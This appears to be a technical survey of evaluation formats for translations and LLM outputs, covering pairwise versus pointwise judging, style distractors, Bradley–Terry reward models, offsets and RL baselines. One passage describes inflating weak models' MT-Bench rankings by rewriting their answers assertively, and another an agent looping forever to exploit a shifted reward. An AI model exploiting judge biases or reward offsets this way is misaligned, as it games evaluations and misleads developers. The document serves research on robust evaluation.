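The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run large human evaluations in both formats. Its annotators used to rank several translations of the same text. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes drawbacks that help explain why the field stopped using such rankings. A system that happened to be compared only with strong competitors was at a disadvantage, unless every pair of systems was compared equally often or a statistical model corrected for the imbalance. An average rank did not show how good the translations were, and the statistical model's output was harder to interpret than an average score. Showing every system's output at once also became impractical when evaluators moved from sentences to whole documents.

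Direct assessment avoided these problems by asking for a score from 0 to 100 for one translation at a time. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), WMT data with such scores, mostly from non-experts, cover 2015 to 2023. Two protocols based on marking errors then replaced direct assessment. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, professional translators mark and classify errors, and a major error generally carries five times the penalty of a minor one. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT introduced in 2024, annotators mark errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that the 2025 evaluation used ESA for all but two language pairs.

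Separate scores could also fail to distinguish systems once most of them were good. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined eight systems from the 2024 evaluation. On a subsample, the official ESA scores put seven of them in one statistically indistinguishable cluster. The small sample was part of the reason, but the full data added only one more cluster, which set apart the human translation. The paper's own protocol, RATE, separated all eight, and it is also absolute. As *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes it, annotators grade the severity of each error on five levels and score accuracy and fluency separately. Absolute judgments can therefore distinguish good systems when annotators answer more detailed questions.

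In the newest protocol, a contrastive version of ESA by Zouhar and colleagues, annotators see several translations of a document side by side but give each an absolute score. In a test on English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and a professional translator, showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points. Annotators did not become more consistent with themselves. When they scored the same translation twice, their scores differed by 9.7 points with one translation on the screen and 10.5 with three.

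Better guidance for annotators can provide some of the same benefit without any comparison. In a smaller trial, Zouhar and colleagues kept one translation on the screen but gave annotators clearer instructions, a tutorial and a description of what each range of scores means. The difference between annotators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, almost as much as it fell when annotators were shown three translations.

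The contrastive scores use an absolute scale, but they also depend on what else is on the screen. The weakest system averaged 58.0 when annotators saw its translations alone and 66.0 when they saw four at a time, while the strongest rose only from 80.4 to 82.5. The gap between them shrank by about a quarter, and the human translation moved from fifth place to third. Zouhar and colleagues also found a very small but consistent bias when a stronger translation was on the screen, a contrast effect of the kind Thurstone described. Evaluators who want to track quality from year to year should therefore keep the number of translations per screen fixed.

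WMT (2026) plans to introduce contrastive human evaluation as one of its largest changes this year. After a decade of scoring one translation at a time, evaluators will again see two translations together, and they will still score them.

### How style misleads model judges

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether the format affects how easily an AI judge falls for style. They told the judge which criterion to apply, then changed a response in a way that should make no difference to that criterion. They used three such distractors:

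- assertiveness, meaning confident and authoritative phrasing;
- prolixity, meaning longer and more complicated wording;
- sycophancy, meaning a flattering or overly agreeable tone.

The judges were two Llama and two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. For comparisons, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and combined the results. For separate scores, the judges used a scale from 1 to 7.

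In one experiment, researchers took existing answers to MT-Bench questions and recorded which of two answers a judge preferred. They had another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer using one of the distractors, with instructions to leave every factual claim unchanged, including wrong ones. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer. Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers directly and about 9% when it scored them separately. The three distractors had almost the same effect, and larger judges were no less prone to flips. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model flipped in 37.8% of its comparisons, and the 3-billion-parameter one in 32.8%.

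A second experiment used pairs of responses designed to be equally good. Each prompt contained three formatting instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, and a program confirmed that the responses followed all of them. A judge assessing only the formatting should have declared a tie. When the judges scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the judge. When they compared the responses directly, they chose a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the judges' prompt offered that option.

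Tripathi and colleagues also showed how a developer could exploit the weakness. They made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in MT-Bench more assertive and reran the evaluation. These models climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved much less in one based on scores.

### Robustness or insensitivity

Separate scores may be stable partly because rounding hides small differences. Stability alone doesn't make scores useful, since a judge that gave every response a 5 would be perfectly stable. Suppose a judge's underlying impression of two answers is 5.2 and 5.0, and an assertive tone adds 0.3 to the weaker one. A direct comparison now favors the weaker answer, because 5.3 is higher than 5.2. Whole-number scores stay the same, because both answers round to 5 with or without the assertive tone. The same rounding would hide a real improvement of 0.3.

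Tripathi and colleagues report some evidence that separate scores are not purely insensitive. In a further experiment, they compared a response that followed all the formatting instructions with an assertive one that broke one, two or three of them. The accuracy of direct comparisons dropped sharply, especially when the response had broken only one or two instructions. Separate scores still ranked the correct response higher about as often as before, so judges scoring this way could detect a broken instruction and ignore the tone. But a broken instruction is a large and checkable fault, and the experiment does not test small differences in quality. The paper also doesn't report how often scores tied on MT-Bench, so we can't tell how much the 9% flip rate there reflects resistance to style and how much it reflects failure to notice anything.

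The closest evidence from a stronger judge concerns small differences rather than distractors. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses in both formats and checked the verdicts against stored reference labels. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the 0-to-100 scale.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
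|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the labels when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible gain over random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The scores tied on 3,662 pairs where the labels favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it was right 78.5% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 66.3% for small differences to 94.1% for large ones. Much of the apparent caution in the scores arose because the scale did not record differences that the model could detect.

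Other recent work shows the same loss of resolution. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges on pairs with a known better response. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the better response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in 42.5%. For InternLM2.5 20B, 69% of pairs were ties. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to measure slight changes in how much a model's answers emphasised particular values. Comparisons detected the changes, with win rates of 55% to 65%, but scores from 0 to 10 were almost unrelated to the strength of the intervention. The problem varies between judges. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight models spread their scores for mathematical solutions over most of a 10-point scale, while two Qwen3 models gave nearly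 everything close to 10.

Scores that bunch together can still rank items as well as comparisons do. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 conference submissions from their abstracts, using both separate scores and Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a number, as in chess. The two methods ordered the papers about equally well, and their rank correlations with human scores were 0.42 and 0.41. But 97% of the separate scores lay between 6 and 8. With an acceptance threshold of 6, the separate scores rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had placed below the threshold, compared with 66.4% for the Elo ratings.

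Changing the threshold removed the Elo method's lead. On all 11,513 scored submissions, Huang and Zhou set each method's threshold so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers had. Separate scores then agreed with the reviewers slightly better than Elo did and required about a quarter as many calls to the model. Both methods were less accurate than rejecting every paper.

Landesberg found a large gain from comparing, while Huang and Zhou found none in the ordering. One likely reason is that Landesberg compared answers to the same prompt, while Huang and Zhou compared conference papers, which usually address different problems and so have less in common for a comparison to cancel. The judges also differed in strength, so we can't tell from these two studies how much each factor contributed.

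These experiments suggest that a comparison amplifies small differences of every kind. This helps the judge identify a slightly better response, but when the responses are equally good, only irrelevant differences can decide the verdict, as in the formatting test by Tripathi and colleagues. Their judges date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's best models, so the rates of 35% and 9% may no longer hold. A developer can repeat the test cheaply by having a model rewrite a sample of losing answers in a more assertive tone, and should count ties as well as flips.

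### A protocol for collecting judgments

Showing every pair in both orders can remove a judge's preference for the first or second position, but no other bias. A response wins if the judge picks it both times, and the pair is a tie if the verdict changes with the order. Bansal and colleagues handled GPT-3.5's comparisons this way. Tripathi and colleagues also combined both orders, and still saw a third of the verdicts flip when they changed the style.

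A high rate of changed verdicts doesn't by itself disqualify a judge. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain why with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the better item wins is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)).

The better item wins 55% of the time when the gap in quality is 0.2 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so a reversed verdict is much stronger evidence of an error at the larger gap. The experiment used six small models to judge school texts and student essays that people had already ranked or graded. On the school texts, swapping the order left Gemma-3-4B's verdict unchanged for only 9% of the closest pairs and 46% of the most distant ones. GPT-5.4-nano was far more consistent, yet the two models' final rankings correlated about equally well with the human ranking (0.68 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano). Across the 12 combinations of judge and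 dataset, consistency on distant pairs predicted the quality of the ranking well, with a correlation of 0.90. Overall consistency was a weaker predictor, and its correlation of 0.56 was not statistically significant. Developers should therefore check for order effects on pairs with a clear difference in quality.

Swapping the order does not remove the effect of wording either. In Yagubyan's small experiment, paraphrasing the instruction changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

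It helps to offer "tie" and "both bad" as separate answers, because judges forced to choose between equal responses will choose based on irrelevant features, and those choices become training data. A tie option only helps if the judge uses it sensibly. The judges in Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test hardly used it. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges comparing search results used it too much, declaring ties in 24% to 45% of pairs in which one passage was more relevant. When these judges did choose, they were right at least 85% of the time. Testing a judge on a few pairs with known answers, some equal and some not, will show whether it declares too many ties or too few.

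A "both bad" option restores a little of the absolute information that a comparison discards. None of these experiments measures how well judges use it, but it adds little work because the annotator has already read both answers. These labels are worth storing even if the training method can't use them. Bansal and colleagues had to drop all the "equal" pairs before training on comparisons, which removed 47% of GPT-3.5's verdicts.

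**Averaging over the judge's possible scores breaks many ties.** A language model assigns a probability to every grade before it writes one. Suppose it gives one response a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 6, and gives another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 6. The most likely grade is 5 in both cases, but the averages are 5.4 and 5.1. Computing them takes no extra model calls. The averages also reflect small stylistic effects that rounding can hide, so a developer should run the distractor test on the averaged scores, not the rounded ones. If a service doesn't provide the probabilities, a developer can approximate them with repeated calls.

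**The right format depends on the noise you expect.** Comparisons by the same judge work well when the shared noise is large or when real differences are too small for the rating scale to capture. Separate scores work well when many responses are equally good, when style could sway the judge, or when the developer needs to know whether a response is good enough to use. Explicit criteria and a description of each grade make those scores more reliable, as the translation trials showed.

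The number of judgments also matters when there are more than two candidates. Four responses need four scores but six comparisons, or twelve if each pair is judged in both orders. Landesberg found that scoring did better than a full round of comparisons when choosing the best of four under a strict budget, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. Putting all the candidates into one prompt takes fewer calls, but it again lets the other candidates influence how each one is judged. When Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 models to rank three responses and then replaced one of them, the order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases. A reasonable compromise is to score every response first, discard those that fail the criterion, and compare only those that tie at the top.

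## Turning comparisons into reward scores

During reinforcement learning, a reward model has to score each response individually. If judges only compared pairs, the developer needs a rule that turns their choices into scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The model and its loss

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. In this notation, the formula given earlier for the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

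σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)).

A response that is 1 point ahead wins 73% of the time. For each recorded comparison between a winner y_w and a loser y_l, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the winner is 1 point ahead, and 1.31 when it is 1 point behind. Each update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with the strongest adjustments when the loser had the higher score.

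Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about annotators. Each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator prefers the response with the higher sum. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would give Thurstone's model instead.

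They also contrast reward modeling with a public chatbot leaderboard that used the same model to rank 130 systems from 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per system on average. In the data for a reward model, each response usually appears in only one comparison, far too few to estimate a separate score for every response. The reward model therefore has to predict scores from features of the text, using what it learned on other prompts.

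### The offset that comparisons leave free

Take any fitted reward model and add a number c(x) to all its scores for prompt x. The number can differ from prompt to prompt. The difference between two responses to the same prompt is then

[r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

The loss depends only on this difference, so the choice of c(x) does not affect the loss on any comparison in the dataset. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would therefore not help determine c(x).

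Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg and gets two good answers. Another user asks how much of a painkiller a small child can take and gets two answers that both give a dangerous dose, though one also advises calling a doctor. For each prompt, 73% of judges prefer the better answer. The table shows three sets of scores that fit these comparisons.

| Answer | Quality out of 10 | First fit | Second fit | Third fit |
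|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg, better | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Egg, worse | 8 | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| Dose, better | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Dose, worse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Every gap is 1 point in all three fits, so they all predict the 73% correctly and have the same loss. In the second fit, a dangerous dose scores as high as a good recipe. In the third, both dangerous answers score higher than both good ones.

A developer can't withhold bad answers by setting a threshold on such scores, because in the second fit any threshold that lets the better egg recipe through also lets through a dangerous dose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities for safety gating. But a single conversion curve gives equal scores equal probabilities, so it can't separate the two answers that score 1. The calibration would need to use the prompt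 as well as the score.

The offset also determines how answers to different prompts rank against each other, so it matters when filtering a large dataset for its best responses or looking for the questions a system handles worst. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose score thresholds for six reward models that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer data. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2.

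The offset doesn't matter when choosing among answers to one prompt. It also doesn't affect which policy has the highest average reward over a fixed set of prompts, because it adds the same amount to every policy's average. During training, a baseline computed for each prompt removes the offset.

In practice the offset is less arbitrary than the proof allows. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested three reward models trained on pairwise preferences and three trained on ratings. In the test described earlier, subtracting average reference scores lowered the human ratings of the selected responses by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the pairwise models and by 0.07 to 0.15 for the others. If the pairwise models' offsets had been pure noise, subtracting the averages would not have lowered the quality of the responses they selected. The offsets are probably informative because a network uses the same features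 on every prompt. If it learns from some pairs that a refusal lowers the score, it will give low scores to both answers when both refuse. The loss doesn't guarantee this, so a developer who relies on the level of the scores has to test it.

### When people judge decisions instead of outcomes

Adding a constant to the reward at each step can change which policy is best when a task has many steps and the policy affects how long the task lasts. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making all episodes the same length.

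In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace the problem to most methods' assumption that a person watching two clips prefers the one with the higher total reward. They argue that people often respond instead to *regret*, meaning how much worse the decisions in the clip were than the best ones available. In their example, an agent loses 1 point per step and each clip lasts two steps, so both totals are −2. The agent makes the best possible moves in one clip, while its moves in the other leave it 4 points worse off than the best ones would have. Most people would surely prefer the clip with the best moves, even though the totals are equal.

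If people judge by regret, a model fitted to their comparisons estimates

optimal advantage = value of the action taken − value of the best available action.

The baseline here is the best action, so the advantage is never above zero. The best response scores 0 whether the request is hopeless or easy. Developers who treat the fitted score as a reward are mistaken, because it is an advantage.

This mistake is harmless if the estimate is exact. The best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less, so maximising the total still leads to the best action each time. But adding the same constant to every score fits comparisons between clips of equal length equally well, so the estimate may be off by a constant. Suppose an agent that loses 1 point per step walks one step away from its goal and then back. The step away has an advantage of −2 and the step back has an advantage of 0,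 so the detour scores −2 in total. If the estimate adds 1.5 to every score, the detour scores 1, and an agent that maximises the total will walk back and forth forever.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, comparing using the scores as rewards with taking the highest-scoring action. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the better method was the one they had predicted based on whether a loop could earn a positive total. A program generated the preferences according to regret, so the runs show what happens if people judge by regret but don't test whether they do. An earlier study by the group found that regret explained a set of human preferences better than total reward did.

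One way to set the zero is to subtract the highest score in each situation from all the scores there. This removed the difference between the two methods in 90 grid worlds, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change which behaviour is best if people do compare total reward. They prefer to include in the training clips some steps after the task ends, each with a reward of zero. This moved the highest scores partway to zero.

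Chatbot training usually treats each response as a separate decision, so the policy only needs to favour the highest-scoring response and the missing constant does no harm. The problem would return if a developer added up the scores over a conversation whose length the system can influence.

### The size of a gap measures agreement

The offset concerns the level of the scores. The gaps between them have a separate problem, which appears when the Bradley–Terry formula is solved for the gap:

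gap = log(p ÷ (1 − p)),

where p is the share of judges who prefer the better response. The gap is 1.1 points if 75% of judges prefer it, 2.2 if 90% do and 4.6 if 99% do.

In the earlier example of a spelling mistake and a medical error, both corrections earn 4.6 points if 99% of judges prefer the corrected answer. But many annotators may not know enough medicine to notice the medical error. If only 70% prefer the corrected answer, that correction earns only 0.85 points, and a policy trained on these scores would gain over five times as much from correcting the spelling. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so the network has to estimate p from similar pairs.

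Disagreement about values also affects the scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains a theorem about the ideal case, where comparisons are unlimited and the model can give any response any score. In that case, the fitted scores rank responses by the average share of comparisons they win against the other candidates, which is the Borda rule from voting theory.

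A response's score and rank can therefore depend on which other candidates the developer included. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the data contain only A and B, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. With C included, A still wins 60% against each opponent. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B now scores higher even though no judge's opinion of A and B has changed. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies of an answer can cause similar shifts, and language models produce many of them.

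### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay for the better answer, in order to measure the size of the gap between answers. Their proof that ordinal comparisons are not enough uses two models and two prompts. Suppose the first model answers a medical question better, the second writes a better poem, and they are otherwise identical. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about medicine and prefers the first model overall, while the other cares more about poetry and prefers the second. Both supply the same comparison labels, so an algorithm that receives only those labels must choose the same model for both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

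The proof shows that no ordinal method can always succeed, but it doesn't show how often such methods fail. It also assumes labels without noise. If judges err more often when the difference between two options is small, how often they choose each option could reveal the size of the difference. Whitfill and Slocum give several reasons to doubt that Bradley–Terry can recover that size. Besides the example of the spelling mistake and the medical error, they point out that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair. Their own data also fit the model badly. The amounts that labellers stated were closer to the centre, with fewer extreme values, than in the logistic distribution that Whitfill and Slocum say Bradley–Terry implies. As described earlier, training on amounts also gave a 56% smaller error in predicting held-out amounts than training on winners did.

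Five labellers provided the more than 25,000 judgments, and said informally that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than choosing a winner. If w is the amount a labeller would pay to replace y with y′, training minimises

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

The labels measure how much better one response is than another to the same prompt, so they are cardinal but still relative. Adding a prompt-dependent constant c(x) to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so here too a dangerous answer to one prompt can score as high as a good recipe written for another.

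Whitfill and Slocum also ran three tests of whether training on amounts leads to better models. They compared direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a version that uses the amounts.

In the first test, labellers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on winners. This test is the best evidence for the method because it directly measures preferences between models.

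The second test used an existing reward model to generate the labels, so the gaps contained no error. Under this condition, the method that received the exact gaps achieved a 50% higher average reward than the method that received only the winners.

The third test fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on the labellers' answers. The table shows how often the trained models ranked the preferred response higher on held-out pairs.

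| Held-out pairs | Trained on winners | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Difference mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Difference mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Training on amounts shifted the model from style to substance, as intended. But over all pairs neither model did much better than guessing, and both were below 50% on substance. The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. With a weaker penalty, training on amounts reached 65% on all pairs and training on winners reached 50%. With a stronger one, both fell to 34%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. Scores on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

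### Is money a common scale?

Whitfill and Slocum chose money because five dollars are worth five times as much as one, while a grade of 5 need not be five times as good as a grade of 1. This assumes that a dollar has the same value to a labeller whatever the amount. To compare labellers, they divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, since a wealthy person may offer more for the same improvement.

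The division removes differences in wealth, but it can also remove differences in importance. Suppose one labeller mostly saw medical questions and offered 100 to 300 dollars, while another mostly saw questions about wording and offered 1 to 3. After the division, their amounts look the same. The correction is safe only if all labellers saw a similar mix of prompts. Each pair in the training data had a single labeller, so the amounts can't be checked against a second opinion. On a small separate set, labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

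The labellers also didn't pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments were broadly similar, but those studies concerned ordinary goods. A labeller asked what they would pay to correct medical advice is valuing a stranger's safety, and may offer less than the patient would. Labellers gave some values relative to a standard improvement worth 1, rather than in money. The amounts are best understood as five people's ratings of importance. They are useful for deciding which errors to fix first, but a developer with a specific application would do better to ask people who know the consequences of the errors.

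### Ratings and comparisons on the same data

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first direct test of rating-based and comparison-based reward models on matched data. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt for helpfulness, then said which was better and by how much. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on either the ratings or the comparisons and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, where a model must give the better of two responses the higher score. The results date from October 2024.

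| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, winner only | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, strength of preference as a margin | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, strength of preference as a weight | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

With 2,985 test pairs, chance can move these figures by about half a point, so regression and weighted comparisons performed about equally well. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format mattered less than using all the information in the labels. Combining the two methods helped a little, and a final adjustment to the model's weights brought the score to 94.1%, then the highest on the leaderboard.

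RewardBench can't detect the offset because it only compares responses to the same prompt. The best model initially predicted helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. After the comparison stage and the final adjustment, its scores on the benchmark's responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. Wang and colleagues warn that such a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. They recommend the rating-based model for filtering data by a fixed threshold. Their annotators could mark both responses as invalid, but the researchers excluded these labels from training.

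Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the missing level in 2026. They started from the fact that the regression error for a group of responses to one prompt is the sum of two parts:

average squared error = variance of the errors within the prompt + (average score − average rating)².

Only the second part determines the offset. In the second fit of the egg example, the scores 1 and 0 have no error within the prompt, but their average is 8 points below the average rating, which adds 64 to the loss.

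The researchers trained small reward models on 5,239 prompts with four rated responses each. They compared three versions: one with the full loss, one with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and one without the second part of the loss. Each model then selected the top 30% of responses from 1,123 new prompts. At the larger model size, people had rated the responses selected with the full loss 0.12 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected without the second part, and 0.11 points higher than those selected with shuffled averages. The version without the second part ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). On HelpSteer2 data, the full loss beat Bradley–Terry by 0.18 points in the same kind of selection.

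A developer who chose a reward model by its accuracy within prompts would therefore have picked the worse one for filtering data. It is less clear whether this matters for the final product. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on data selected with and without the prompt-level information and detected no difference between the models.

### Repairing the scale

Several fixes add information to the loss. In the table, m is the strength of the preference, w is the amount an annotator would pay, and h is a separate rating.

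| Label | Loss for one pair | Does it fix the offset? |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | −log σ(r_w − r_l) | No |
| Strength as a margin | −log σ(r_w − r_l − m) | No |
| Strength as a weight | −m × log σ(r_w − r_l) | No |
| Amount of money | (r_w − r_l − w)² | No |
| Separate ratings | (r_w − h_w)² + (r_l − h_l)² | Yes |

A margin requires a larger gap between two answers' reward scores when annotators saw a larger difference between the answers. A weight makes a pair marked "much better" count as much as three pairs marked "slightly better". *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) adjusts the margin for each pair, on the grounds that the plain loss treats all pairs alike, however much their answers differ in quality. These methods help account for the relative importance of improvements, but two dangerous answers can still both receive high scores.

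Regression on ratings fixes the offset but brings back the noise that comparisons cancel. A harsh rater lowers the average for a prompt just as bad answers do. The method therefore works best when several people rate each response, or when the developer has corrected for how harshly each person rates.

Another option is to predict absolute quality levels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to give each response a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. Training on comparisons raises the probability that the winner's grade is higher than the loser's. Grades of 9 and 8 meet this condition, but so do grades of 2 and 1, so the bounded scale alone does not determine how good the responses are in absolute terms. The method adds a coarse label to some responses to supply this information. "Bad" shifts probability towards grades 1 to 3, "normal" towards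 4 to 6 and "good" towards 7 to 9.

In a test on 100 responses that experts had chosen as good and 100 they had chosen as bad, the model trained without these labels mostly graded the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below it, probably because the underlying language model already associated high numbers with good text. Training on the labels moved the good responses to grades 7 to 9 and the bad ones to 1 to 3. It also cut the calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%. The 200 test responses were clear-cut, though, and a threshold for releasing answers has to work on borderline ones, which are harder to grade. Training on the labels also lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%. The paper attributes this drop to errors in the labels, since an AI had produced most of the labels with only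 simple manual correction.

Judges could also compare answers to different prompts. The difference between two such scores includes c(x₁) − c(x₂), so these comparisons constrain the offsets relative to each other. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. But a judge comparing an egg recipe with medical advice can no longer rely on the prompt's difficulty to cancel out.

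The last repair sets the zero at a reference answer. The developer scores a stored answer to the same prompt and uses

r(x, y) − r(x, reference answer).

The offset cancels, and a score of zero now means "as good as the reference". If a pharmacist wrote the reference for the painkiller question, and judges would prefer it to the better of the two dangerous answers 99% of the time, that dangerous answer scores −4.6. If a weak model wrote the reference and also gave a dangerous dose, a dangerous answer can score zero or more.

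Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment with averaged references shows the risk of using references of uneven quality. Two small language models wrote the references, and subtracting the references' average score from each response's score replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses. The newly selected responses had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, lower than the 3.15 to 3.31 of those they replaced. For a score of zero to mean the same thing on every prompt, a developer needs either references of equal quality or a trusted rating of each reference to add back to the difference.

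## Choosing a baseline for reinforcement learning

The offsets that comparisons leave in a reward model need not harm training, because reinforcement learning subtracts a baseline from each reward. A suitable baseline removes any offset shared by all the rewards for a prompt without changing the goal of training. Some steps that developers add to this subtraction do change the goal.

### Why the subtraction is safe

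Take a single prompt. The policy gives each possible response y a probability π(y), and the response earns a reward r(y). The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Training needs the gradient ∇J, which measures how J changes as each weight of the network changes:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute this sum. But ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y) ÷ π(y), so

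∇J = Σ π(y) × r(y) ∇log π(y).

The right side is an average over responses drawn from the policy. A developer can therefore sample a response, multiply its reward by ∇log π(y) (the eligibility in Williams's rule), and get an estimate of ∇J that is correct on average. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that each step then looks like ordinary supervised training on the model's own answers, with a weight on each answer.

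Now subtract a baseline b that does not depend on the sampled response. On average, the subtraction changes the estimate by

b × Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b × Σ ∇π(y) = b × ∇(Σ π(y)) = b × ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. The expected update stays the same whatever b is.

The noise does depend on b. For one weight of the network, write g for its part of ∇log π(y) and E for an average over responses. Since the mean of (r − b)g is fixed, its variance changes only through the mean of its square, and subtracting b changes that by

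b²E[g²] − 2bE[rg²] = E[g²] × b(b − 2b\*), where b\* = E[rg²] ÷ E[g²].

If b\* is positive, any baseline between 0 and 2b\* lowers the variance, with the largest reduction at b\*, and a baseline above 2b\* raises it. When the size of g is unrelated to the reward, b\* is the expected reward on that prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) calls this expected reward, or *value*, the standard near-optimal choice.

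For example, suppose the policy produces each of the two egg recipes from the previous section, which scored 9 and 8, with probability 1/2. Suppose also that raising a single weight makes the better recipe more likely, with g = +0.5 for the better recipe and −0.5 for the worse. Without a baseline, the update is +4.5 when the policy produces the better recipe and −4 when it produces the worse. The average is +0.25, but half the updates are large and in the wrong direction. With a baseline of 8.5, the update is +0.25 in both cases.

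A reward model with a different offset might score the same recipes 1 and 0. The average score is then 0.5, and the update is again +0.25 every time. In general, adding an offset c(x) to every reward for a prompt x also adds c(x) to any average of those rewards, so subtracting the average cancels the offset exactly. With a single baseline for all prompts, the offsets don't generally cancel. They don't change the expected update, but they add noise to individual updates.

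### What different baselines cost

Developers have several ways to estimate the expected reward. Suppose rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p. For any baseline that is independent of the response, the average squared advantage is

p(1 − p) + (average baseline − p)² + variance of the baseline.

This is a rough guide to the noise in the update. The table works it out for p = 0.25.

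| Baseline | Extra cost | Average squared advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 |
| Running average over all prompts, here 0.6 | Almost none | 0.31 |
| Learned critic, if its prediction is exact | A second network | 0.19 |
| Reward of the greedy response | One more response per prompt | 0.25 if that response is wrong, 0.75 if it is right |
| Mean of the seven other responses in a group of eight | Eight responses per prompt | 0.21 |
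| Mean of all eight responses | Eight responses per prompt | 0.21 after rescaling |

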